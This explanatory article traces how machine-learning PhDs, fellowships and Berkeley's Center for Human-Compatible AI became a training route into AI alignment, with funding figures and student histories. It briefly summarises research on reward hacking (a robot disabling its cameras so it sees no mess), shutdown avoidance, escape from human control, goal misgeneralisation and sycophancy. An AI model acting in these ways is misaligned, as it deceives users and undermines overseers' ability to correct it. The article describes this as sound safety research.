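# The machine-learning PhD as a route into AI alignment: fellowships, academic labs and their effect on the research

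## What is a machine-learning PhD, and why did alignment funders turn to it?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A PhD in machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn from data, takes three to seven years depending on the country and trains a student to do original research. Until about 2016, people working on alignment had little contact with people taking such degrees. Since then, a growing number of alignment researchers have come through PhD programmes, often on fellowships from Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that now operates as Coefficient Giving, or the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

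### How the degree works

American students usually enter with a bachelor's degree, spend a year or two on courses and a qualifying exam, and finish in five or six years, sometimes seven. British and continental European students more often arrive with a master's, take few courses and finish in three or four. In both systems the student works under an advisor, a professor who proposes the first problems, reads the drafts, has a large say in when the thesis is done and later writes letters of reference. The professor, the doctoral students and the postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts who already have a PhD) make up a faculty group. Advisors differ a great deal in how much time they give students, and applicants find it hard to tell in advance how much they will get.

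Machine-learning researchers publish mainly through conferences, unlike researchers in most sciences, who publish mainly in journals. Dewey (2017) noted this in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for the subject. Researchers submit a paper of about eight pages by a fixed deadline to a conference such as NeurIPS or ICML. Three or four anonymous reviewers, some of them doctoral students, score it for novelty, correctness and evidence. The researchers reply, and a senior reviewer decides whether to accept the paper. Conferences reject roughly three papers in four. A typical thesis combines several accepted papers under a common introduction.

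This schedule means students need a problem that gives a result within months and that strangers in the field will recognise as a contribution. Even an important question has no natural reviewers if it falls outside every established subfield.

Most graduates who stay in research either pursue a faculty post, usually doing a postdoc first, or join a company's research lab, where managers look at much the same list of papers as a faculty hiring committee would.

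### Who pays, and what the money decides

Doctoral students in computer science seldom pay their own tuition and living costs. Some teach in return for tuition and a stipend, but many more are supported by their advisor's research grants. Dewey described the usual academic grant as covering part of a professor's time and much of the time of several students.

Suppose a professor wins a three-year grant to improve object recognition in drone footage and uses it to pay a student's tuition and stipend. Her chance of renewal depends on her yearly reports to the funder about object recognition. If the student would rather study whether a recognition system can detect its own errors, he can do so as long as she can present the results as progress on the grant. Otherwise, she would have to find other money for him. A student who wanted to work on alignment in 2014 had a worse problem, because hardly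 any professor had a grant for it.

A PhD fellowship pays the student directly, so the advisor gets a group member at little or no cost and has less reason to refuse an unusual topic. The student can also change direction without putting anyone's grant at risk. But the advisor must still be willing and able to supervise the topic, the group usually owns the computers, and reviewers still decide what counts as a result.

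Fellowships were already familiar in computer science departments. Facebook (2017) reported more than 800 applications for a fellowship programme it had started in 2010, which had supported over 50 doctoral students by January 2017. A funder who wanted students to study alignment could therefore give grants to professors for work on that topic, or fellowships to students who might choose it.

### The rationalist route

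Many of the people working full time on alignment in 2014 had come to it through LessWrong rather than a machine-learning PhD. LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning that grew out of an earlier blog called Overcoming Bias, published long arguments that a powerful AI system would not share human values by default. Readers who were convinced could go to a workshop, meet others and, if they knew enough mathematics, start on the open problems of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. They didn't need a degree or a publication record to begin. MIRI had started in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and spent years mainly on publicising the problem. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research, mostly on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents. It remained small, with expenses of $1.65 million in 2015.

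Very little of this work earned credit in a machine-learning department. Much of it appeared on blogs or in technical reports, and its questions often didn't fit any academic subfield. In 2016, Open Philanthropy assessed five recent MIRI results before deciding on a grant, and for one of the papers it found only one outside reviewer with the right background. It also thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers dismissive of the alignment problem and others afraid to work on it in case colleagues associated them with MIRI.

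Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had formed a similar impression after moving to San Francisco in 2013. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that people in machine learning seemed uninterested in such risks, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, without having definite reasons to dismiss them. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an FLI interview, reported that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. These impressions agree, but they come from people with a stake in the matter, none of whom surveyed a department.

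Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI bears on the value of academic training. Four technical advisors, seven computer science professors and one graduate student reviewed MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisors' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially better. The comparison covered only five pieces of work, which MIRI had chosen, favouring newer staff at the funder's request. The reviewers also thought much better of one paper, on formal proof, than of the rest. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked time for enough discussion. If that is right, the lukewarm reviews are better evidence of how the research was regarded than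 of how good it was.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000. It later gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). University funding was in addition to this support for MIRI.

### FLI's grants of 2015

The first organised attempt to bring in professors began with a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. After the conference, many academic and industry researchers signed an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for a research programme, most of it for technical work on AI, according to an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015).

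FLI planned to spend about $6 million in a first round, and nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. Open Philanthropy followed the selection closely, concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, and added $1,186,000. It described the round as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) lists some of the 37 winning projects. Three concerned systems that learn what people prefer by watching their behaviour. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main association of AI researchers, proposed to study how a learning system can diagnose its own failures in new situations. A MIRI researcher also won a grant, and some of the money went to work on economics, law and policy.

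The grants totaled about $7 million across 37 teams for up to three years, an average of less than $200,000 a team, which would support perhaps one or two doctoral students. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy spoke to applicants who considered withdrawing because such a small award barely justified the work of applying, and it suspected that some strong proposals from leading institutions had been lost for that reason. It tentatively gave the same explanation for the shortage of winners working on deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind most of the decade's advances. If so, the small grants kept some of the researchers closest to the systems in question out of the first round of academic funding.

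### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

A PhD student needs a thesis topic as well as money. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, June 2016) provided a list of topics. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The paper covers only accidents, cases in which a designer has an objective in mind but the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected, and sorts them by what went wrong.

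The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. If its designer writes down the wrong objective, the robot may knock over a vase because that route is quicker (a negative side effect), or switch off its cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Even if the designer knows the right objective, it may be impractical to check often whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, for example, but it can only occasionally ask people what is theirs. The paper calls this problem scalable oversight. The last two problems arise in learning. The robot may experiment with mopping and put a wet mop into a power socket (unsafe exploration), or carry habits from a factory floor into an office where they do damage (distributional shift).

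Each problem comes with first attempts at a solution and the reasons they fall short. To discourage side effects, one could penalise the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state, $s_i$, and the initial state, $s_0$. A robot trained that way would resist every change, including those made by other people. A better penalty compares the future the robot brings about with the future under a passive policy $\pi_{null}$, in which it stands still. This isolates the robot's own effects, but it fails when standing still is dangerous, such as when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. One could then replace the passive policy with one that is known to be safe but mediocre, and search for improvements to it. A doctoral student could test any of these in a small simulated world.

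The suggested experiments were just as specific. One was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its stated confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech, where existing systems made more errors and remained overconfident. That experiment could make a conference paper because it had a public dataset, a known weakness and a number to improve. Distributional shift and safe exploration also had a sizeable earlier literature, so there were researchers who could review new papers on them. Reward hacking and side effects had much less, and the authors called their suggestions there preliminary.

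Amodei and colleagues chose this tone deliberately. They argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines, and that invoking them invited imprecise speculation. They described MIRI's work as being at "a more philosophical level" than their own, which had an empirical focus. Olah (2016), announcing the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative. Krakovna (2016), writing for FLI in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, welcomed the paper as a milestone in setting concrete research objectives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treated its list of problems as a commonly cited taxonomy, but used real cases to look for aspects of safety that such frameworks miss.

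The paper was less independent of the funders than its authors' employers suggest. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy, and recommended the paper as a guide to the research it most wanted to fund. Four of the six had also advised on the MIRI grant. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, appears in an early Open Philanthropy report as a doctoral student at Stanford. A small group of people trained in machine learning therefore helped to judge the older research programme and wrote the most prominent alternative to it. Their judgement may have been sound, but their advice on the grant and their paper are not independent evidence for the academic approach.

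### Open Philanthropy's case for universities

Karnofsky once took experts' silence as a sign that they had good counterarguments to MIRI. The reception of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and the Puerto Rico conference changed his mind. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, which leads naturally to wanting to build one.

Karnofsky set out the plan in May 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more, defining it as AI that would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The organisations working on the risks had few people with substantial experience in mainstream machine learning, and the field's culture and institutions gave its researchers little incentive to work on them. He wanted leading researchers to take leading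 roles in this work. He expected to fund, among other things, academic centres and "pipeline building", meaning programmes such as fellowships that would produce people who knew both the technical field and the risks.

He gave two further reasons. First, pushing a line of research without the support of leading researchers could make the whole subject look less serious. Second, even if the early work proved useless, the grants would lead more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the problem later, when it mattered more.

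The plan assumed that machine-learning researchers were unfamiliar with the arguments rather than firmly against them. To check this, Karnofsky's staff asked 35 researchers for a conversation, seeking out sceptics in particular, and spoke to 25. Most had spent little time on the question and seemed broadly supportive, and strong sceptics were rarer than expected. A few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably understates scepticism in the field.

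By 2017 Dewey could also draw on experience from the first grants. He said machine-learning departments already had people with the skills alignment needed, whereas Open Philanthropy did not know where to look for people to work on policy and strategy. The field lacked professors to host students, students who wanted to work on its problems, and workshops where both could meet. Dewey also liked field growth as a target because a funder can track it, while nobody can rerun history to see which grants improved the long-term future. That is a fair reason to count researchers, though the count does not measure whether their work makes AI safer.

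A PhD takes years, and Open Philanthropy was prioritizing scenarios in which advanced AI came within about twenty years. Dewey argued that recruiting doctoral students early was still among the best ways to get experts, even if time was short, because they already had many of the necessary skills. This argument is strongest if students do useful alignment research during the degree. If the benefit comes only after graduation, an American student who started in 2018 would contribute little before 2023 or 2024.

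That made students' choice of research topic important. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to communicate, so its staff spent long hours talking with professors before making grants. Its early academic grants went through those professors, including $5.6 million in August 2016 for the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. A fellowship would give students more say in what they studied. Dewey hoped to offer one that autumn and called it experimental. The first class followed in May 2018, with "a broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018).

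## How did the Center for Human-Compatible AI train its students?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) there in August 2016, two months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive* still describes him as its director. CHAI began holding an annual workshop in 2017, and Timelines quotes its purpose as turning the field towards systems that are "provably beneficial to humans".

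Most AI systems maximise a stand-in for what people value, such as clicks, money or correct predictions. CHAI's *Our Research* argues that nobody knows how to write "be good for humanity" as a quantity to maximise. Russell and his colleagues wanted machines that remain uncertain about what a person wants and learn it from her. They also wanted researchers to be able to prove, under stated assumptions, that such machines leave her better off. Students who joined CHAI in its early years usually worked on some part of that programme.

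### The grants

Open Philanthropy gave $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI, according to the centre's notice of 29 August, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016). Open Philanthropy's staff knew of no mainstream academic as senior as Stuart Russell, CHAI's founder, who was more focused on the risks they cared about. They expected a centre to make it easier for curious researchers to learn about the subject and consider a career in it. They had also been studying how earlier philanthropists built new academic fields, and had the impression that the successful ones very often funded new centres.

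Russell already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency) and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this was already committed, and Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money. He estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant came to $1.1 million a year, which was more than half of the first-year estimate but only a sixth of the eventual one. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for that decision, because it was months away and few applicants win such grants.

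Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, in two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field. Both conditions concerned whether CHAI had become established, which it could do without training anyone well.

Open Philanthropy gave a further $200,000 over two years for research by graduate students and postdocs. Good Ventures, the foundation that provides most of Open Philanthropy's money, dates this grant to November 2019 in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a January 2021 renewal of $11,955,246 over five years, a figure that Open Philanthropy revised in April 2024. Open Philanthropy wanted CHAI to use the renewal to expand both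 its research and its student training. The three grants total $17.7 million. The renewal averaged $2.4 million a year, about a third of what Russell had hoped to spend eventually. Its five years, counted from the award date, ended in January 2026.

### How a student got in

CHAI cannot admit doctoral students itself, so applicants apply to a Berkeley graduate programme, usually the one in electrical engineering and computer science, and compete with all its other applicants. They may mention CHAI in the application, but CHAI's *Work With Us* states that staff cannot review it or give feedback, and that they will gladly discuss supervision once the university has admitted the applicant. The centre therefore gives little help at this stage to someone who has strong views about AI risk but a thin research record. Students with strong records can also enter the department with no interest in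 AI risk and come across the subject later.

Several of CHAI's best-known students came to it late. Rohin Shah started his PhD in 2014 on program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and joined CHAI in his fourth year after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered, according to *Our People*, the centre's roster. Michael Dennis had worked in theoretical computer science. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jaime Fernández Fisac both began their PhDs in 2013, three years before the centre opened. A few students took degrees in other fields, such as Vael Gates in neuroscience and Thomas Krendl Gilbert in machine ethics and epistemology.

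This history makes it hard to say how much CHAI changed its students. Shah had decided to work on alignment before he joined, so his later work on it is partly a selection effect, reflecting who entered the group. But by 2017 he could move to a funded group without leaving his university. For students like him, the centre's main contribution may have been to make changing subject easier.

Some students also had their own funding. Cassidy Laidlaw held a US defence fellowship for graduate students in science and engineering, and Karim Abdel Sadek, who started in 2025, has a PhD fellowship for research on cooperative AI.

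### Several advisors for one student

CHAI's founding faculty came from several parts of AI and from psychology. At Berkeley, Russell worked on probabilistic reasoning and decision-making. Pieter Abbeel had developed algorithms for apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a task from demonstrations, and used them to make a helicopter perform stunts that only exceptional pilots can fly. By then he worked mostly on deep reinforcement learning, training neural networks by trial and error. Anca Dragan studied how robots should act around people. Tom Griffiths was a cognitive scientist who compared what people do with the best possible solution to the problem they face.

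The combination suited the research programme. A machine can use someone's behaviour to infer what she wants only if it has some model of how people's wants lead them to act. Most machine-learning researchers used a crude model in which people simply pick the best action. Researchers in Griffiths's field had better models and knew how to test them on human subjects, and Dragan's and Abbeel's students could test whether robots that used those models worked.

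Three of these professors, Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, jointly advised Hadfield-Menell. With them he wrote the 2016 paper that introduced assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer, and a 2017 paper on when such a machine would let itself be switched off. Joint supervision had a more visible effect on a follow-up by Fisac, Gates and Hadfield-Menell with Dragan and Griffiths. Earlier solutions to assistance games had assumed that the person and the robot were both perfectly rational and could agree on a plan in advance. Fisac and his colleagues instead used a model from cognitive science, in which the person is pedagogic and the robot is pragmatic. The person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, as a cook might pick up the teapot first to show that she is not making coffee. The robot interprets her actions on the assumption that she is trying to teach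 it and sometimes makes mistakes. The results suggested that robots built this way collaborate more competently.

Gates, whose advisor was Griffiths, also brought in an experimental method. With Dragan, Griffiths and another Berkeley engineer, Gates asked participants to settle a conflict between the preferences of several agents. The researchers then tried to fit a quantitative model to the answers, hoping to establish a baseline of what people consider fair and compare a future AI system with it. A student in an ordinary machine-learning group would have had little reason to run such a study, and probably nobody to ask how to do it.

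This mixture became less common later. Griffiths moved to Princeton, as did Tania Lombrozo, a Berkeley psychologist on CHAI's faculty list. CHAI lists 20 current doctoral students, of whom 12 name an advisor. Russell advises 11 of the 12, five of them jointly. Of those five, only Micah Carroll is co-advised by another founder, Dragan. The other four have co-advisors from elsewhere in the university, such as Claire Tomlin, who works on control theory, and Sanjit Seshia, who works on formal methods, the mathematical checking of hardware and software. No student on the list names Griffiths as an advisor. The later students still combined fields, but they combined Russell's field with other parts of engineering and theory more than with psychology.

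The founding group also included Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja at Michigan. They seem to have had a much smaller part in the training, since every doctoral student on CHAI's main list is at Berkeley. One of Halpern's students, Oliver Richardson, did come to CHAI as an intern.

### Interns and the students who taught them

CHAI has taken interns since 2017. For 2026 it offered internships of 12 to 16 weeks, paying $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 a month for remote work, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, a machine-written summary of the advert on an effective altruism website. Applicants needed a background in machine learning, mathematics or a related subject, and research experience helped but was optional. According to the same summary, interns usually produce a workshop paper as first author, meaning the person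 who did most of the work. Workshops are small meetings attached to the big conferences. Their reviewers are more lenient, and their papers count for less than conference papers. But an applicant to a PhD programme who has a workshop paper, and a letter from a researcher who watched her write it, has much of what an admissions committee looks for.

CHAI therefore uses the internship to get around its inability to admit students. At least four of the 20 on the roster had been interns first. One of them, Erik Jenner, was a master's student in Amsterdam when he came to work with Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student, on making learned reward functions easier to interpret. (A reward function is the score that a reinforcement learner tries to maximise.) Jenner started his own PhD under Russell in 2022 and later supervised an intern himself.

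Some interns were already doctoral students elsewhere, at Duke, McGill or Warwick for instance, and came for a few months to work on a topic that their own department may not have covered. For others, the internship was a short retraining from another field. Edmund Mills, for example, had a PhD in materials science, with a thesis on fuel cells, when he came to work on ways to test researchers' explanations of language models.

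Professors did little of this teaching. The roster lists nine interns as having worked with Gleave and eight with Scott Emmons, another doctoral student at the time. CHAI's most recent list of mentors has ten people, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, and includes none of the founding faculty. One can object that a newcomer who spends three months with a second-year student learns from someone who is still learning, and has less chance of a letter from a well-known professor. The arrangement also has advantages. A student mentor has more time than a professor and is closer to the code. Mentors also get practice in choosing a problem that a beginner can finish in a summer and in directing someone else's work. Most doctoral students get little of this practice before they have their own group.

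A typical product is a NeurIPS workshop paper on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. Henry Papadatos, a master's student from Switzerland, came to CHAI to look for flaws in systems that learn from human preferences, and the doctoral student Rachel Freedman supervised him. They added a penalty based on a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity, and CHAI reports that the penalty reduced sycophancy.

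### Postdocs and research engineers

In June 2021, five months after the renewal grant, Russell wrote to colleagues at other universities about a new set of research fellowships (*Postdoc fellowships available at Berkeley*, 2021). The fellowships lasted two years, with a possible extension to three. CHAI asked for a PhD in computer science, statistics, mathematics or theoretical economics and a good publication record, but did not require previous work on controlling AI systems. The centre promised fellows considerable freedom in choosing projects, and they could advise students and teach courses.

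The fellowships let researchers who had already finished their PhDs do what Shah had done as a student. Benjamin Plaut earned his PhD at Stanford and now studies how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Khanh Nguyen had worked on using human ratings to train text generators before that became a standard way to train chatbots. Michael Cohen came from Oxford, where he wrote his thesis on a more traditional alignment question, the conditions under which an advanced planning system would try to escape human control.

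CHAI has also employed a few research engineers, who build software for experiments and do not need a PhD. One of them, Cody Wild, had been a data scientist at a security company. Another, Steven Wang, worked at CHAI from 2018 to 2021 after reading a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers. He then took a master's in Zurich. Academic groups seldom have research engineers, because grants rarely pay for them, and students often write and maintain their own code. An engineer saves students time and shows them how professionals write software. But CHAI's roster lists only two former engineers and one current one, Ian Baker, who works on recommender systems with Jonathan Stray.

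### Seminars, a newsletter and the annual workshop

Doctoral students work mostly on their own projects, and CHAI brings them together in a weekly research seminar that anyone at Berkeley may attend. Within months of opening, it also published an annotated bibliography, which was useful because the field had no textbook. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly set of summaries of new work, grew out of similar emails inside CHAI, according to Timelines. He opened it to the public in April 2018, so new students elsewhere could follow much of the same reading as those at Berkeley.

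CHAI held its first workshop over two days in May 2017. For the tenth, on 4–7 June 2026, it planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026), discussion would follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule helps company employees talk about work in progress, but it also gives outsiders little information with which to judge the meeting.

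The poster session is probably the most important part of the workshop for students. Attendance is by invitation, but anyone presenting an accepted poster is guaranteed a place, so a doctoral student without connections can get in by submitting a good abstract. The 2026 call covered CHAI's old subjects, such as assistance games and probabilistic programming, and many newer ones, including interpretability, safeguards for language models and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use).

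### Critch, MIRI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

CHAI was a mainstream academic centre, but people from the rationalist world helped to set it up. The most important was Andrew Critch, who had a Berkeley PhD in mathematics and had worked as a trader before joining MIRI as a research fellow. MIRI gave him leave to help launch both CHAI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports university groups working on risks to humanity's survival. In March 2018 he became CHAI's first research scientist, and MIRI announced in that month's newsletter, quoted in Timelines, that he would keep advising MIRI's staff from his "new academic home". He still works at CHAI part-time but spends most of his working week running a company, Encultured AI.

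The CHAI roster lists logical uncertainty, one of the central topics of agent foundations, among Critch's interests. But he and an intern, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, worked on a conventional machine-learning topic, the mathematical properties of a standard algorithm for inferring goals from behaviour. Daniel Filan, a doctoral student of Russell's, also moved towards machine learning. In 2016 he had worked with Marcus Hutter and others on when an idealised agent would rewrite its own goals. At Berkeley he studied how people might understand the inner workings of trained neural networks, and took on several interns to help.

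BERI provided practical help, such as employing Russell's executive assistant, J.P. Gonzales, who works at CHAI. Pereira also advertised an operations job at CHAI on the Effective Altruism Forum, with the details on BERI's website. This suggests that BERI helped to recruit other staff, though it is unclear from the advert who would have paid the salary. An outside charity can often hire faster than a university, which uses its own procedures and pay scales. With such help, professors and students spend less time booking rooms and flights.

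CHAI and the rationalist community also drew on some of the same people. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, and at least four of CHAI's former interns had helped to run local effective altruism groups before they arrived. These interns were already concerned about AI risk when they came to Berkeley, and learned there how to turn that concern into a machine-learning paper. For some people, then, the rationalist and academic routes were stages of the same career.

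### CHAI in 2025 and 2026

CHAI's founding faculty has partly dispersed. Google DeepMind made Dragan head of its AI safety and alignment work in 2024, and Amazon hired Abbeel the same year, though CHAI still lists both as Berkeley professors. Abbeel had also combined academic and industry work in 2016–17, when he was a research scientist at OpenAI as CHAI was getting started. Halpern has died. Russell remains and advises most of the students who name an advisor.

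CHAI's dependence on Russell is its most serious weakness as a place to train. He also speaks in public, writes and directs a second Berkeley centre, on ethics and science, all of which compete with students for his time. Co-advisors and postdocs make up for some of this, but they could not easily replace him as the senior professor who makes alignment a respectable thesis topic. That role was a large part of Open Philanthropy's reason for funding the centre.

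Two newer members of the Berkeley faculty have joined him on the list, but neither works mainly on alignment. Emma Pierson applies machine learning to inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang studies public health and human behaviour. Both have looked for postdocs. UC Berkeley (2026) presented Chang's lab as part of CHAI and offered work on modelling human behaviour with AI, while UC Berkeley's *Postdoctoral Employee* offered work in Pierson's lab on AI for the health and social sciences. One of the current internship mentors, Raj Movva, is a student of Pierson's who builds tools that help scientists form hypotheses from medical data. He has also done work closer to alignment, on finding undesirable examples in the data used to train chatbots. An applicant who wants to work on alignment now has to check what each mentor studies, because not everyone at the centre focuses on it.

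The number of students is uncertain as well. Seven of the 20 doctoral students on the roster started in 2019 or 2020, so some have probably finished and left. At least one entry still describes the student as an undergraduate. The roster also omits Movva, and it lists three students who started in 2024 and one who started in 2025.

The recent papers have followed the field from robots towards language models, while keeping Russell's idea that a machine should know the limits of its knowledge. Nguyen, Plaut, Tu Trinh and Mohamad Danesh (two postdocs, a master's student and an intern) built a public benchmark for a problem they call learning to yield and request control, in which a system must decide at each point whether to act alone or hand over to an expert whose help is limited. In a companion paper, the same four asked whether such requests can prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which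 a trained system remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. CHAI summarises their answer as "mostly yes", with substantial weaknesses in the current methods.

Other work concerns whose preferences a system should follow when people disagree. Freedman and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday argued at the ICML conference that developers should draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other ways of combining preferences, when training systems on feedback from many people. An intern, Tianyi Qiu, addressed a related question in a NeurIPS workshop paper. CHAI has also published a proposed definition of political neutrality for AI systems.

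## Whom did Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship fund, and on what terms?

Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship, which began in May 2018, paid doctoral students directly, whichever university they attended, whereas CHAI could train only students whom Berkeley had already admitted. Open Philanthropy chose a class each spring until 2022 and committed about $8.7 million to about 40 students in all.

### The terms

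Fellows received $40,000 a year for living expenses and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs, according to *AI Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants. Open Philanthropy also paid their tuition and fees. Funding began in the year of selection and lasted until the end of the fifth year of the PhD, with possible renewal after that. A new student could therefore get five years of support, while one selected in the fourth year could count on about two.

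Five years of living and research money would come to $250,000, excluding tuition. The average award was only about $218,000 including tuition, probably because most fellows were already partway through their PhDs. Of the 41 fellows whose biographies Open Philanthropy published, only six had not yet started.

Fellows could spend the money with few restrictions. They could intern anywhere but didn't have to, and Open Philanthropy claimed no rights over their results. They could postpone the award, as Cassidy Laidlaw of CHAI did in 2022, or take it to another research group or university. Open Philanthropy also promised to try to keep supporting fellows who wanted to leave academia and do independent research.

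Applicants described their research interests, but fellows could change topic within AI as often as they liked. Their "broad mandate" also extended beyond choosing a thesis. Open Philanthropy asked them to discuss with other students and professors which research mattered most, and then to do whatever they thought most likely to make AI turn out well. When it announced each of the first four classes, it said it planned to bring the fellows together once or twice a year.

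### How Open Philanthropy chose the fellows

Full-time PhD students in AI or machine learning could apply from any country and in any year of study, as could undergraduates applying to doctoral programmes. Applicants sent a two-page research statement, a CV and up to three letters of recommendation. In the fellowship's last years, two of the funder's staff, Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal, read the statements with outside advisors from machine learning. Applicants were told in advance that the two knew the field in general terms but were not experts in any part of it.

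The statement had to cover what the student wanted to study, why she cared about it, and how it related to the risk of a global catastrophe from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy thought it could learn more from a student's motives and reasoning than from her immediate plans, so it would accept either a plan for research it already considered valuable or evidence that she was thinking carefully about how her work bore on the risks. In principle, a student working on image recognition could be accepted if she explained well how failures on unfamiliar photographs might carry over to far more powerful systems.

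Open Philanthropy's description of the students it wanted became narrower over time. Each time it announced a class, it said it had looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects central to the student's research. A student could have that interest without believing that AI might destroy humanity. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) relayed the call for the 2021 class, which welcomed students interested in "any research topic within AI". In the last version of the guide, Open Philanthropy wanted a compelling case that the applicant's future work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe.

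It is unclear whether the narrower wording came in time to affect the last class. The guide mentions Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so Open Philanthropy finished the guide that year or later. But Open Philanthropy was still using the older phrase about long-term, large-scale impacts in October 2021, when Bergal advertised the 2022 round to a mailing list for women in machine learning. The staff had changed by then. Dewey had been responsible for the first four classes, jointly with Catherine Olsson in 2020.

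### The five classes

Open Philanthropy's announcements give the following totals. The acceptance rates and the amounts per fellow follow from them by division.

| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Accepted | Total award | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | under 3.9% | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | under 4.6% | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | under 2.7% | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
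| 2021 | 4 | 397 | 1.0% | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not published | unknown | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |
| All | 40 | | | $8,710,000 | $218,000 |

The figures for 2021 are doubtful. Open Philanthropy announced four fellows that April but published five biographies, and Good Ventures' record of the grant says that Open Philanthropy recommended $1.3 million for five. Perhaps one student joined late and nobody corrected the announcement. Counting five would bring the total to 41 fellows and the 2021 acceptance rate to 1.3%. For 2018, Good Ventures lists a recommendation of $1,135,000, which is $110,000 less than Open Philanthropy's own figure, for the same number of fellows. Open Philanthropy warned that its totals were estimates because tuition and exchange rates would change, which may explain the difference. Using Good Ventures' figures for both years brings the cost of the five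 classes to $8.9 million.

The average for 2022 is low because FLI paid half the cost for five of the eleven fellows, and another fellow, Adam Gleave, was already in his fifth year.

The number of applicants more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but the number of places did not keep pace. In 2021 Open Philanthropy chose its smallest class from the largest pool on record. Most likely, its staff found few applicants who were both excellent and interested in the right questions, although they may also have had little time to look. Money was probably not the reason, since *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (Karnofsky, 2019) reported that the organisation was recommending well over $100 million in grants a year.

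Most of the 41 fellows studied at four universities: 12 at Berkeley, 11 at Stanford, and four each at MIT and Oxford. Some were already accomplished researchers. The first class included Noam Brown, who had helped build the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker, and Chris Maddison, a founding member of the AlphaGo project who was both a doctoral student and a research scientist at DeepMind. Two members of the 2019 class, Lydia Liu and Max Simchowitz, had each won a best-paper award at ICML the year before.

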